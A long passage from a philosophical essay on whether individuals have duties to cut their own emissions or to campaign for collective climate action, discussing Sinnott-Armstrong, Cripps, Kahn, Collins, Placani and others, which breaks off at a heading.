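Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's clearest new argument is against estimating the harm of one act by dividing up the total harm. The philosopher John Nolt calculated in 2011 that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of two future people. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that what matters is the difference an extra act makes, not the group's effects divided by the number of acts. The Colorado handout illustrates this with neurons, which together produce a mental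 image of an elephant, though it doesn't follow that each neuron produces a bit of the elephant. Skjerve and Lavik agree that division alone proves nothing. However, it gives the right answer if harm rises on average in step with emissions, so the dispute depends on how the climate behaves. On that question, Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018) quotes Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong on the "fiendish complexity" of the pathways from emissions to extreme weather. This complexity makes the harm of one drive hard to trace, but it isn't evidence that the drive does no harm.

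They also reject the objection that joyguzzling undermines a person's political duties, which is the objection that matters most to the case for politics over abstention. They say only that individuals "might have moral requirements" to take steps to get governments to act. The 2005 paper's remark about Sunday driving suggests why the objection fails, since a person can drive on Sunday and campaign on Monday. To defend the objection, a critic would have to show that the drive takes something from the campaign, such as time or credibility. But the drive takes only an afternoon, and few people know or care how a private citizen spends it.

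### Pinches, peanuts and nasal spray

Skjerve and Lavik think the debate has conflated three kinds of case. In a drop-in-the-ocean case, each act does a very small but real harm. In an overkill case, the harm will happen whatever the person does. In an emergence case, the acts do harm together, but no single act does any by itself.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if even the tiniest harm made an act wrong, people would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik's most convincing reply is that a small harm is a reason against an act, to be weighed against the act's benefits. Pinching someone's finger for no reason is wrong, even though the pain lasts only a second. Cooking is important enough to justify a little harm, but a joyrider could go for a walk or take an electric car instead. This reply works against the Sunday drive only if the drive does some harm,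 which Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt, and if that harm is enough to outweigh an afternoon's pleasure.

Skjerve and Lavik's example of overkill is a passenger who keeps eating peanuts on a plane while a doctor tries to save a man having a severe allergic reaction to nuts. The passenger has every reason to think the damage is already done. Most people would still disapprove of him, but Skjerve and Lavik leave open whether he violates an obligation, because they don't think emissions are a case of overkill. Nobody knows that it is too late to save the climate or that voters will never support serious cuts.

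For the sake of argument, they then accept that joyguzzling is an emergence case with a threshold. Refusing a measles vaccine is similar, since it may harm nobody else until too many parents refuse and the disease can spread. They add that the harm of joyguzzling is grave, that the driver foresees it without intending it, and that she acts legally and without coordinating with anyone else. If enough people stopped, the problem would shrink or disappear, and people are constantly urged to stop.

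To show that obligations can exist in such cases, Skjerve and Lavik describe a pharmacist faced with two customers who want to buy all his Sudafed, a nasal spray. He suspects that they are going from shop to shop collecting ingredients for methamphetamine. If he refuses to sell it, they will get it next door. Skjerve and Lavik think he should refuse anyway.

He probably should, but the example doesn't fit their own description. A man who expects his customers to get what they want whatever he does is in an overkill case, and they have declined to say whether overkill creates obligations. He also knowingly supplies his customers' joint criminal plan, and most people would object to that even if they saw nothing wrong with a Sunday drive.

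Their objection to Sinnott-Armstrong's airport example is stronger. They agree that travellers may talk in the original version, where little is at stake and nobody has asked for quiet. But suppose an electric cart has crashed into a crowd and the paramedics can't hear one another over the noise. A traveller who kept chatting because everyone else was chatting would be behaving badly. This case is much closer to joyguzzling, and it suggests that the original verdict depended on how little a missed flight matters. Sinnott-Armstrong could still reply that a single voice near the paramedics might make a difference, while denying that a single drive would.

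Skjerve and Lavik infer from these examples that every case with the features they list involves an obligation. Two persuasive examples and the lack of a clear counterexample give this general rule some support, but they don't establish it.

### Obligations that a community has reason to enforce

Skjerve and Lavik have a second reply, for readers who still think that only the difference an act makes can matter. They distinguish autonomous from heteronomous obligations. A person has an autonomous obligation if she has sufficient moral reason to follow a norm, and a heteronomous one if her community has sufficient moral reason to enforce the norm through praise, criticism and shame. The harmlessness of one drive may settle whether she has an autonomous obligation to give it up, but it is irrelevant to whether she has a heteronomous one, because a community deciding what to discourage has to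 consider all the drives together.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that a near-universal social norm against joyguzzling might create a requirement, but they limit their claim to cases where no such norm exists. Skjerve and Lavik answer that norms don't arise on their own, and that whether people should promote one is itself a moral question. They point to the Me Too movement, in which public criticism quickly changed how men could acceptably treat women. They also argue that anti-corruption laws rarely work where citizens see nothing wrong with bribes. If they are right, laws against pollution may also need the support of personal norms.

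But this reply shows only that a community might do well to treat the drive as wrong. That doesn't refute Sinnott-Armstrong, who denies that the drive is wrong but already allows for public condemnation, guilt and shame. Blaming people can be useful even if they don't deserve it. Whether blame would be useful here is also uncertain. Me Too condemned behaviour that had identifiable victims, which made it easier to condemn than a Sunday drive. Sinnott-Armstrong himself thinks that blaming someone who acts no worse than others is normally counterproductive.

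### From a reason to a requirement

A more recent reply leaves these examples aside and starts from a concession. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong don't deny that there is a pro tanto reason to refrain from joyguzzling, only that this reason amounts to a requirement. But if a significant moral reason counts against an act and nothing of moral weight counts in its favour, it is hard to see why refraining wouldn't be required. Sinnott-Armstrong chose the drive because so little justified it, which made his conclusion striking but leaves him with little to weigh against that reason.

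His better answer is that the reason against the drive is too weak to outweigh even a modest pleasure, though this makes it harder to explain why people who save fuel deserve praise, or why habitual joyriders should feel ashamed. He could instead answer that some good acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, are optional even when the reasons for them are strong. But most people think donating a kidney is optional because the donor gives up so much, and someone who skips a drive gives up very little.

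### The principle missing from the survey

Sinnott-Armstrong never puts the political duty through the tests he applies to the drive, and it would fail most of them. A citizen's failure to write to her legislator is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, she intends no harm by it, and most people don't write either. Skjerve and Lavik make the same point about voting, which they think only a heteronomous obligation can justify. But if a community's reasons for promoting a norm are enough to create a duty to vote, they may also be enough to create a duty not to joyguzzle.

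Johnson bases the duty to organise on a general duty to promote the common good, which would still hold even if he is wrong about restraint and the climate. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against restraint doesn't depend on any account of the commons, though a single sound principle would defeat it. But he gives no reason for the political duty. He could borrow Johnson's, but a duty to promote the common good would also count against the drive if the drive did even a little harm. He needs a principle that requires the driver to write to her legislator without also requiring her to give up the drive.

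## How does a duty of everyone together become a duty of each person?

Only a great many people acting together can stop climate change, so if anyone has a duty to stop it, all of them together seem to have it. But they have no leader, no meetings and no way of making decisions together, so it isn't obvious that they can have such a duty, or what it would require of each person. A fuller account of the political duty than Johnson's or Sinnott-Armstrong's has to answer both questions.

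### The beach and the bridge

In *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, Cripps gives two examples. In one, a child is drowning off a beach, and saving her would take most of the holidaymakers there, who have no plan or leader. In the other, hundreds of people crowd onto a bridge that can hold only fifty, and if it collapses, it will injure children swimming below. No one can change the outcome alone in either case, but the holidaymakers are only failing to help, while the people on the bridge are creating the danger.

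The two examples match two of the grounds on which Cripps (2013), in *Climate change and the moral agent*, defends what she calls a weakly collective duty. This is a duty of people who are not yet an organised group to organise as needed to achieve something together. In the climate case, they would have to limit warming, help people adapt to it and compensate those for whom this help comes too late.

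The ground of aid starts from the principle that people should prevent serious suffering if they can do so without significant sacrifice. Cripps extends it to people who can't yet act as a group but could learn to in time. This ground applies to affluent people everywhere, however much they emit.

The argument from harm starts from the principle that people must not do serious, foreseeable harm to others. Placani quotes three conditions under which Cripps holds an unorganised set of people collectively responsible for a harm. First, their actions together cause the harm, and they know this or should have foreseen it. Second, they know or should have foreseen that enough others are acting the same way. Third, each of them could have acted differently without a comparable sacrifice. People who push onto a visibly overloaded bridge when they could wait their turn meet all three conditions.

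A person belongs to the responsible set only if she contributes more than a level that would be harmless if everyone kept to it. For the climate, that is the level of emissions per person at which climate change would get no worse. She must also be able to avoid the excess without giving up a fundamental interest, so a family that burns fuel only to cook and keep warm is not responsible.

In a summary of the book for the University of Edinburgh, Cripps adds two more grounds. Younger people share an interest in limiting climate change that they can secure only together, so they owe it to one another to organise. Anyone who takes the problem seriously also feels torn between her own life and the harm she is part of. Organising would relieve this conflict, so Cripps thinks people owe it to themselves too. This last ground depends on the others, because nobody would feel torn unless she already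 had some reason to act.

### From "we ought" to "I ought"

A duty that people have together doesn't automatically pass to each of them. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, Stephanie Collins (2017) compares the assumption that it does to concluding that every brick in a ten-metre wall must be ten metres tall.

In *Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2019) tries to fill in the missing step with a case of two hikers who find a third trapped under a fallen tree that neither can lift alone. If each hiker asks only what is best given what the other does, she can conclude only that she ought to lift if the other lifts. Both may then keep waiting, or each may treat the other's inaction as an excuse. But a hiker can also use what Schwenkenbecher calls "we-reasoning", which means first asking what the two of them could achieve together and then doing her part. In Schwenkenbecher's view,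 people have an obligation together when they can only carry out the best option together and each has sufficient reason to rank that option first.

It's clear what doing one's part involves for two hikers, but ambiguous for a billion emitters. If the best outcome is that everyone halves their emissions, a person's part seems to be halving her own. But if the others carry on as before, she is like a hiker trying to move the tree alone. Schwenkenbecher points out that most people would expect a hiker to show that she was willing to help, and to persuade her companion if he hesitated. Applied to the climate, this suggests that a person's part is to get others to act. So we-reasoning can explain why each person has a duty, but not whether that duty is to cut her own emissions or to promote political action.

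### Three things a person could do

Cripps distinguishes three duties that a person might have while the crowd is failing in its own.

A mimicking duty requires a person to do what a fair collective scheme would have required of her, though no such scheme exists. For example, she might cut her emissions to the share that a fair treaty would have allowed her. A promotional duty requires her to help bring about the needed collective action, for instance by campaigning for a carbon tax. A direct duty requires her to reduce the harm or help its victims, alone or with a few others, for instance by sending money to people who have lost their homes in a flood.

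On the beach, a holidaymaker who only mimicked would wade out to take her place in a human chain that nobody else had joined, and the child would still drown. On the bridge, mimicking would mean stepping off, which would at least reduce the load. So mimicking is easier to dismiss when a person could help with a rescue than when she is part of the danger.

Mimicking appeals to many people because it seems fair. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody should have to do more than she would if everyone else did their share. Cripps recognises the attraction, but she denies that mimicking takes priority on grounds of fairness, consequences, Kantian ethics or virtue. One reason to agree with her is that a person who does more than her share has a complaint against the people who shirk, not against the victims. Collins uses this distinction to argue that unfairness among those who could help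 doesn't always reduce what they owe to the people who need help.

Cripps puts promotional duties first, supplemented by direct ones, because she thinks this is effective, efficient and fair. To illustrate effectiveness, she imagines that a dam has broken above a heavily populated area. Bystanders could each pull a few people out of the water, or they could organise, mend the dam and rescue everyone still in danger. If they only pull people out, the water keeps coming. Some remedies, such as Cripps's example of a global fund to help countries adapt, are also impossible for individuals acting separately.

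An organised effort can also be more efficient, since well-meaning groups that act separately may compete for the same money or work against each other. It can be fairer too, because it can make those who did most to cause the problem contribute, whereas they may bear the least of the burden if only willing people act. Cripps thinks people owe the victims an effective solution, and owe it to one another to make that solution fair and efficient. If these aims conflict, she puts protecting the victims first.

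However, these are mostly advantages of a working scheme, and a single person can only campaign for one. If her campaign fails, she will have protected nobody and given up her evenings while others gave up nothing. The case for promotional duties therefore depends on the chance that promotion works. The dam example is also a poor test of whether promotion comes before cutting emissions, because the bystanders who act on their own are rescuing victims, which is a direct duty.

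In *Justice, integrity and moral community*, Cripps (2017) describes the order of priority as "open for debate" and adds that it may vary from person to person. Her 2020 model for choosing what to do treats all three kinds of action as possible ways to promote collective progress.

### A precaution that each person owes

Kahn assigns the duty to take precautions directly to each person, so she doesn't need to derive it from a collective duty. She also denies that the users of a pasture are collectively responsible for ruining it. Following the philosopher Tracy Isaacs, she accepts that organisations can be responsible for what they do, as can people who share a goal and adjust their actions to one another. But herders who are each trying to feed their own animals fit neither description.

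Kahn classifies the ruin of the pasture as an essentially aggregative harm, which occurs only when many actions combine and is more than the sum of any separate harms they do. She thinks no individual or group is responsible for it, but she doesn't regard it as mere bad luck, since people cause it.

Kahn considers forbidding all contributions to such harms, but thinks this would paralyse people, because so much of what they do contributes to some harm. It could also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Buying goods made in a poor country may contribute to a harmful system, but the workers there would lose trade if the buyer stopped. Kahn therefore asks only for reasonable precautions.

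Her argument can persuade people who reject any general duty to promote the common good, since most of them accept a duty not to harm others. But the comparison with a firework display is weaker when very many people are involved. Safety measures make the display safer, while one person's campaigning hardly changes the chance that billions of people will reach an agreement.

Kahn admits that large numbers of uncooperative users may be a serious problem for her view. One reply she suggests draws on the philosopher Christopher Woodard, who argues that a person can have reason to play her part in a good pattern of action even if others probably won't play theirs. But this reply brings back the shared point of view that her argument seemed to do without. It could also support playing one's part in a pattern of restraint, and Kahn acknowledges that some of her replies may support a duty to cut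 back alone.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gives priority to organising to create institutions that prevent these harms reliably, fairly and efficiently. But she argues that people also have a duty of restraint when serious harm is imminent, organising would take too long and restraint could help prevent the harm. She believes climate change has several unknown tipping points, beyond which the damage becomes much worse. If one of them may be close, the duty of restraint plausibly applies already.

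### When nobody did enough to owe a remedy

Collins starts with harm that a group has already done. In 1979, an Air New Zealand jet on the wrong flight path crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The official inquiry blamed the airline's incompetent procedures more than any particular person. Collins sees a similar difficulty in climate change. The convenience of any one drive or flight plausibly outweighs the small harm it does, but together these trips will harm millions of children. She calls this a collective duty gap, meaning that a group has caused harm that calls for a remedy but no member did enough to owe one.

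We can't always assign responsibility by finding individual wrongdoing, because every employee may have acted reasonably on the information they had. The philosopher Christopher Kutz suggests that people who intentionally take part in a joint activity are accountable for what the others do. Collins replies that drivers who have never met don't share an intention to have private transport.

Collins also denies that a set of people like "polluters" can have a duty, because only an agent can act and so only an agent can have a duty to act. An airline is an agent because it has its own procedure for making decisions, but polluters as a group have none. On this view, polluters have no common duty to divide into fair shares, and the only question is how much each person can be morally required to do.

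If this is right, Cripps can't treat the weakly collective duty as belonging to the crowd over and above its members. But she could treat it as each member's duty to help the others organise. She could also still talk about fair shares, because a fair share can be what a fair scheme would assign.

Collins partly explains how a shared duty becomes each person's duty by appealing to the commitments people make to one another. Suppose Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts in the town square. Bert carefully wheels his piano away after a performance, but it falls and breaks Anne's foot, and he can't pay her hospital bill. Collins thinks Charles has a duty to help, because people who exchange commitments take on a duty to support each other if their reasonable efforts go wrong. She compares this to insurance.

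In the same way, many employees and employers have committed to one another to keep a company profitable. If the company pollutes as a result, they have a duty to help remedy the harm, even if their own work did no harm. An aircraft cleaner may never have made such a commitment.

This seems to include and exclude people for the wrong reasons. A junior accountant loyal to her employer could owe more for climate change than an heir who flies constantly for pleasure and has never had a job. Collins accepts that commitments won't fill the whole gap. Her argument is also about remedying harm, so it doesn't by itself favour pressing for a law over paying compensation.

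### Whom each argument binds

The choice between these arguments affects who has the duty and how much others can demand of them.

| Basis of the duty | Who has it | How strict it is | Does it cover people who don't contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good (Johnson) | Everyone | Imperfect, so it leaves open how much to do and when | Yes |
| Aid (Cripps) | Affluent people who could organise | Limited by significant cost | Yes |
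| Harm (Cripps) | People with avoidable emissions above the harmless level | Arguably stricter | No |
| Precaution (Kahn) | Everyone who contributes | Reasonable efforts, and more than a bystander owes | No |
| Commitment (Collins) | People who committed to one another to pursue an aim that led to harm | Limited by how much morality can demand of each | Yes, if they made the commitment |

Suppose a wealthy woman lives in a solar-powered house and emits very little. She has a duty to press for climate policy under Johnson's argument and Cripps's argument from aid, but not under Cripps's argument from harm. Kahn thinks even users who keep to a fair share add to the total, so she would probably still count the woman as a contributor. A minibus driver in a poor country may emit too much but have no other way to feed his family. He has no duty under Cripps's argument from harm and a less demanding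 one under Kahn's argument.

People usually think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, so the argument from harm seems to justify asking for larger sacrifices. But Cripps acknowledges a dispute about whether this holds when nobody intended the harm and each person has little control over it.

The argument from harm can also justify coercion. Liberals generally accept that a state may restrict people's freedom to prevent them from harming others. Cripps (2011), in *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion*, applies this principle to harm that people cause together. She concludes that members of the global elite who object to coercive climate measures have to justify their objection. This supports the case for collective schemes, which depend on enforcement.

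Unlike a duty of aid, a duty based on someone's membership of a harmful group seems to be one she can escape, since she could stop being a member. Placani argues that she should do so.

### Leaving the group

Placani accepts both Cripps's conditions for collective responsibility and her test of membership. She then describes ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. They don't know that the straps are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. No single strap adds noticeable pressure. Placani thinks that once the passengers see what is happening, each of them should let go if they can. She would say the same if there were a billion passengers. She thinks emitters should likewise stop contributing as far as they can.

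Placani and Cripps disagree about what duty follows when people are collectively responsible for a harm. Cripps thinks their primary duty is "naturally a collective one", to do something about the harm together, and that each person then has a duty to promote that joint effort. Placani replies that the emitters are not an agent, only the individuals who emit. Placani argues that since those individuals are doing the harm, the primary duty of each is to stop, and that telling them to organise first treats the harm "as if someone else" were doing it.

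Placani also objects to Cripps's dam example, because the bystanders did nothing to break the dam. In her version, they are pulling pieces out of it themselves, and the first thing each should do is stop. This is a good correction, because Cripps's example fits a duty of aid and shows little about what people owe when they are doing the damage.

If a group is nothing more than its members, the members have to act, but it doesn't follow that they must first stop contributing to the harm. They could also fulfil their duty by organising. Placani adds that the duty not to harm is stricter than a duty to promote collective action. But Cripps derives one version of the duty to promote from the same principle of not harming, so the comparison doesn't favour restraint. Placani and Cripps disagree about what that principle requires of a person who can't end the harm by stopping.

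We can test this by changing the subway case. Suppose a passenger can reach the emergency cord only by hanging on to her strap for a few more seconds, and pulling the cord will stop the mechanism. She should clearly hold on and pull it. If she let go at once while the other nine held on, she would stop contributing but miss the best chance to save the victim. So promoting a solution can come first when the two duties conflict. But once she has pulled the cord, she has no excuse for holding on, even if the cord fails.

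People who leave a group may still have duties because of harm they helped cause before leaving. Placani says that people who stop taking part can escape responsibility for what the group does. That is plausible for harm the group does later, but a passenger who held her strap for ten minutes may still owe something to the person she helped to choke. Similarly, many well-off people have emitted far too much for decades, and they could still have a duty to help organise compensation even if they stopped today.

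It's also unclear what leaving the group achieves if one person's emissions make no difference. Placani disputes that premise, citing the philosopher John Broome's rough estimate that one person's lifetime emissions destroy more than six months of healthy human life. If he is right, each person has a strong reason to cut her emissions whether or not she belongs to a responsible group. If he is wrong, leaving the group keeps her from taking part in the harm but protects nobody, and Placani has to rely on the intuition that a passenger should let go of the rope even if it will tighten anyway.

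Placani's argument is most persuasive where restraint requires little sacrifice. She uses the philosopher Henry Shue's distinction between subsistence emissions, which people need for a basic standard of living, and luxury emissions, such as those from a pleasure trip by private plane. She counts a Sunday drive in a gas guzzler as a luxury. She would start with clear luxuries and expect more restraint as clean alternatives become cheaper.

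Someone who bases the political duty on harm therefore can't easily excuse her own avoidable emissions by pointing to her campaigning. She could avoid this problem by basing the duty on aid alone, but she would then lose the main reason for asking more of polluters than of bystanders.

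## What must a person do to promote a collective solution, and how much?

A duty to promote a collective solution is easy to follow when there is only one thing to do. In 2017, Australia asked its voters in a national survey whether to allow same-sex marriage, and anyone who thought justice required it could do her part by answering yes. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher give examples like this in their chapter *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, but they warn that most cases are much harder. Someone who wants to press for climate regulation could march, write to her legislator, keep a campaign's accounts or stand for office, but she can't do everything. They argue that a duty shared by all citizens remains moot without either a rule for dividing the work or a method that helps each person decide what to do.

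Cripps proposes such a method, which she calls the cooperative promotional model. Under this model, a person has a duty to act with other willing people, as far as she can without unreasonable sacrifice, to promote fair, efficient and effective global progress on limiting climate change and adapting to it. The duty applies to most people in richer countries and to the rich minority in poorer ones.

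People can act together without a formal organisation. Climbers who find several injured tourists on a hillside can do so whether they are the local rescue team or strangers who each go to the nearest casualty. But the people willing to help can't yet act as a single group worldwide, so a person has to choose among smaller groups that can act, from a few neighbours to a charity or the vegan movement. Cripps sets out four steps for choosing.

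### One big boat or several small ones

Cripps illustrates the steps with a rescue. Fifty people are stuck on a small island without adequate boats, and forecasters expect a dangerous storm the next day. Twenty people on the mainland want to help. They could use one big boat, which is most likely to succeed but can't sail in certain unlikely weather. Or they could use several small boats, which are riskier but would be the only option in that weather.

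**People should work out a good division of effort.** If the mainlanders have enough people and equipment, they should prepare both rescues. For example, using invented numbers, if the big boat needs fourteen people and the small boats need six, the twenty mainlanders can prepare both. If the small boats need ten, an even split would leave the big boat four people short, so the mainlanders would do better to agree on one plan.

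Climate groups can complement each other in the same way, by working on different parts of the problem or by keeping different options open until it is clear which will work. They can also hinder each other. Cripps contrasts people who want to make intensive farming more sustainable with people who want organic, wildlife-friendly farming and much less meat and dairy. Both may care about the climate, but they may set back that cause if they campaign against each other.

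Which role a person should take depends on her skills, her position, how much each role would require her to sacrifice, and which groups most need help. An engineer might repair the big boat, while someone who gets acutely seasick shouldn't have to crew one. A film star or chief executive can often achieve more than other people for the same personal sacrifice.

People should adjust for other people's mistakes. If seventeen of the twenty mainlanders start work on the big boat, which needs only fourteen, the small boats will be three people short. An engineer who would be most useful on the big boat should then consider crewing a small one instead.

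Because of this adjustment, Cripps rejects two simpler rules. Under the first, each person does what would be her part if everyone with the duty did theirs, which is a poor guide when many of them will do nothing. Under the second, she does her share of the best plan for everyone who is willing. But willing people also make mistakes, and they may favour projects close to home or fail to find out what others are doing.

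People should change what they are doing when the facts change. For example, if the weather becomes settled, those preparing the small boats should help launch the big one.

The rescue is much simpler than climate politics. All twenty mainlanders are willing, want the same thing, can see what the others are doing, and will know by the next day whether the plan worked.

### Five hours a week

Imagine that Ruth, a bookkeeper in a farming town, has five spare hours a week and four groups want her help. A national campaign wants a carbon tax, a local group is putting solar panels on the school roof, a charity raises money for flood defences abroad, and a few residents are trying to persuade their undecided legislator to vote for a clean energy bill.

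These efforts don't conflict, so Ruth can ask where she would help most. The solar group has a waiting list of volunteers, because people like working on something they can see from the street, so she rules it out even though her friends are in it. The charity needs people who are good at asking strangers for money, and Ruth is very bad at that.

The carbon tax campaign pays its bookkeeper $30 an hour. If Ruth did the work unpaid for five hours a week, fifty weeks a year, the campaign would have another $7,500 to spend on organisers. But she also keeps the accounts of forty local farms. The legislator listens to farmers, and Ruth is the only member of the residents' group who knows any.

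Ruth could reasonably choose either to talk to the farmers or to do the campaign's accounts. Her choice depends on how likely the farmers are to change the legislator's mind, and on how much one vote matters to the bill. If she thinks they have a one in ten chance of winning a decisive vote, she should probably talk to them. If she thinks the chance is closer to one in a thousand, she should probably do the accounts. No one can tell her the true figure, and two careful people with the same evidence could easily disagree about it.

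Some other choices would be hard to defend, such as joining the solar group's waiting list just for companionship, continuing to lobby the legislator after the final vote on the bill, or spending the whole year researching her options. Five hours a week comes to about 250 hours a year, so 25 hours of reading and asking around would already take a tenth of her time.

### How much is enough?

Calling five of Ruth's hours "spare" assumes something about what she owes, since she could probably find ten if she gave up television and twenty if she gave up seeing her friends.

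Johnson regards the duty to organise as imperfect and thinks nobody can specify exactly how much time and effort it requires. He also thinks a large enough sacrifice can override a moral obligation, so Ruth wouldn't have to ruin herself for the campaign. But his account sets no minimum, so someone who signs one petition a year could claim to have done her duty.

Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, sets a very low minimum. He agrees with Johnson that a person's main obligation is to support collective efforts, but thinks governments are unlikely to restrict emissions severely enough in time. He argues that people in these conditions can have an obligation to vote green, but not to take up more demanding forms of advocacy. On this view, Ruth may keep all five hours if she votes green.

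This kind of pessimism is a better reason to reconsider what Ruth works on than to let her stop. If governments miss a temperature target, people will still need flood defences, and limiting further warming will still be worthwhile. Cripps's duty covers adaptation as well as cutting emissions, so it doesn't lapse when a target becomes unrealistic.

Cripps's provisional upper limit is that a person doesn't have to accept serious interference with a central human interest, even temporarily. For example, no one has to break a leg, suffer a debilitating illness or spend even a few weeks away from their young children. The duty can also give way to other duties, such as caring for a severely disabled partner.

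Below that limit, Cripps is stricter than Johnson. She allows people to rely on approximations, but not to settle knowingly for a worse result when they could reasonably achieve a better one. If Ruth could do twice as much good by giving up television, she would need a better reason to refuse than feeling that five hours is enough.

The limit is easiest to apply to a single large sacrifice, but campaigning usually requires many small ones. Losing one more evening never seriously interferes with anyone's life, but losing every evening for twenty years might. Cripps counts the total burden of a person's actions towards the limit, which seems right, but it means that Ruth has to judge when her small sacrifices add up to a serious one.

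Other people's failures don't raise the limit either. Cripps follows the philosopher Anja Karnein, who argues that such failures can change what a person has to do but not how much she can be required to sacrifice. If nobody else will talk to the farmers, Ruth may have to do more than her fair share, but only up to that limit.

The limit might be quite different if the duty rests on the harm people do, since most people accept that avoiding harm can require large sacrifices. The dispute between Augustin Fragnière and the philosopher Colin Hickey bears on this limit. In *How Demanding is Our Climate Duty?* (2018), Fragnière argues that adding to climate change is less wrong than doing equal harm in an ordinary way, such as by injuring a person directly. He concludes that a person's most important projects can sometimes outweigh her duty to cut emissions, especially if she has no alternative.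 He adds that people can still cut their emissions a good deal without endangering those projects.

Hickey (2021) says in *The Demandingness of Individual Climate Duties* that Fragnière relies on a difference between concentrated and spread harm and on the importance of moral thresholds. But it isn't clear that spreading harm makes any one emitter much less responsible, because many emitters spread harm over the same victims. Taking $10,000 from one family could ruin it, while taking a dollar from each of ten thousand families would ruin nobody. But if ten thousand people each take a dollar from every one of those families, each family loses $10,000.

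Hickey argues that Fragnière's argument fails even on Fragnière's own assumptions. He shows that anyone who wants to limit climate duties needs a better argument, not that those duties are extremely demanding. Both are also writing about the duty to cut emissions rather than the duty to campaign. If Ruth has to campaign because she can help people at a moderate sacrifice, whether the harm she does is spread out or concentrated doesn't affect how much she must do.

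It would matter more if her duty to campaign came from her own emissions. Suppose she wants her five hours for a novel she has been writing for ten years. If Fragnière is right, and his argument extends to campaigning, the novel might sometimes come first. Cripps says that a person's projects count in deciding what cost is reasonable, but it's unclear whether giving up a novel would seriously interfere with a central interest.

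Cripps admits that her limit may be too low. In an emergency on this scale, she suggests, people might owe the kind of sacrifice that countries have expected in wartime. Her model can also affect private life. In *Intergenerational Ethics and Individual Duties*, she applies it to duties to future generations and includes, in many cases, a duty to have a small family. For someone who has always wanted four children, that is a much larger sacrifice than five hours a week.

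### Too much to know, too little agreement

Cripps raises three challenges to her own model, and each removes something that made the island rescue simple.

A person who follows the four steps has to estimate each group's chances, how the groups' plans fit together, what she and others are good at and where other people will go wrong. She might do as much as can reasonably be asked of her before she has worked out what to do. Cripps replies that any view that compares long-term consequences has this problem. People can divide the work by setting up organisations to compare approaches, as some already compare charities for donors who want to save the most lives. They can also rely on existing groups to coordinate with one another. Ruth would then only have to choose a group that suits her skills and allow for biases she could reasonably be expected to know about.

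This makes the task manageable, though the advice may not be very good. Campaign groups compete for volunteers and money, so Ruth should be wary of what each says about its own importance. The effect of an hour of lobbying is also much harder to estimate than the number of lives a medicine saves.

People who want to stop climate change may also disagree about what else matters. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, supports climate action but opposes most tidal barrages and lagoons, and some wind farms, because they harm wildlife. Some people might withdraw their support if climate policy threatened something else they valued. Others might keep pushing an unpopular option and gamble that everyone else would give way.

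Cripps expects people who sincerely care about fairness to agree on it well enough to act. She excludes those who use the word to defend large future allowances for countries that have polluted most in the past. But she concedes that other conflicts of values will probably prevent the most efficient solution.

Many people with the duty don't want to do anything. The willing have to persuade them, change the rules so that they must take part, or find other ways to make them bear a fair share. Cripps doubts that this will ever work completely, so some willing people will have to do extra for a long time. She accepts that this may be needed to start collective action, but she doesn't want a permanent scheme that excuses everyone else.

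### Does the amended duty still guide action?

In response, Cripps revises the duty. A person should do what she can without unreasonable sacrifice, acting with willing others in the way that best promotes effective progress, and make that progress as fair and efficient as is feasible. Preventing severe harm comes before sharing the burden properly.

The change helps with some real decisions. Suppose Ruth's carbon tax campaign must choose between two bills. The first taxes all large polluters and would probably fail, while the second exempts steelmakers and would probably pass. The original duty required progress that was fair, efficient and effective, and neither bill offers all three. Under the amended duty, Ruth should support the second bill if that is the best way to protect people from climate change.

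But what is feasible depends partly on what campaigners demand. If they accept the exemption at once, they may never find out whether they could have passed the fairer bill. Ruth can use the amended duty to rank her aims, but not to decide when to stop fighting for fairness.

It also doesn't settle how far she may follow her other values. Cripps considers a bird lover who would do most for the climate by promoting tidal lagoons. She could be required to promote the lagoons despite her concern for the birds. She could be allowed to work on something else, such as aid for adaptation, as long as she didn't obstruct a feasible scheme. Or she could be free to campaign for an alternative until everyone had agreed on a plan. Cripps leans towards letting her work on something else, because requiring her to promote the lagoons seems too demanding and letting her campaign against them could delay protection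 for people in danger.

This is a sensible compromise, but it departs from the amended duty, which requires the bird lover to do what best promotes effective progress. If adaptation aid does less good than promoting lagoons, Cripps has allowed her values to outweigh some protection for the victims. That may be acceptable, but Cripps should then reword the duty to allow it.

It also leaves disagreement about which schemes would obstruct progress. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher warn that reasonable disagreement could give citizens conflicting duties, or undermine the shared duty altogether. One of Ruth's neighbours might campaign for a lagoon because she thinks it is the quickest source of clean power, while another opposes it because he thinks wind turbines would be quicker. Both could have followed all four steps carefully, and their efforts would still cancel out. Cripps's ban on obstruction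 can't settle their dispute, because each believes the other is causing the delay.

Such conflicts limit the duty but don't remove it. Most of what Ruth could do with her five hours isn't controversial among people who want climate action, and the steps still give her reasons to leave the solar group's waiting list, use her contacts and move on after the vote. The model helps least with how much she must do. Morality could require far more than five hours of her under Cripps's limit, while Maltais would ask only that she vote, and the four steps are compatible with either answer.

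## Does one person's political action make any more difference than abstaining?

Ruth can use Cripps's four steps to find where her five hours would help most, but only if five hours can help at all. A critic may well doubt that they can, since elections with ten million voters almost never end in a tie, and one more letter will hardly sway a legislator who already has nine thousand. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky accepts that a very large petition or protest could change a government's decision, but she finds it hard to believe that the decision would depend on any one ordinary person's signature or attendance.

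Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong say much the same about one person's emissions. If a driver may keep driving because it makes no difference, she can apparently skip the letter for the same reason. This is worrying, as Fanciullo explains in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, because if no single act makes a difference, its effects seem to give nobody a reason to refrain. People who all follow their reasons will then together produce the bad outcome. By the same logic, nobody would campaign for a law even in a country full of people who want it.

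### Johnson's reply

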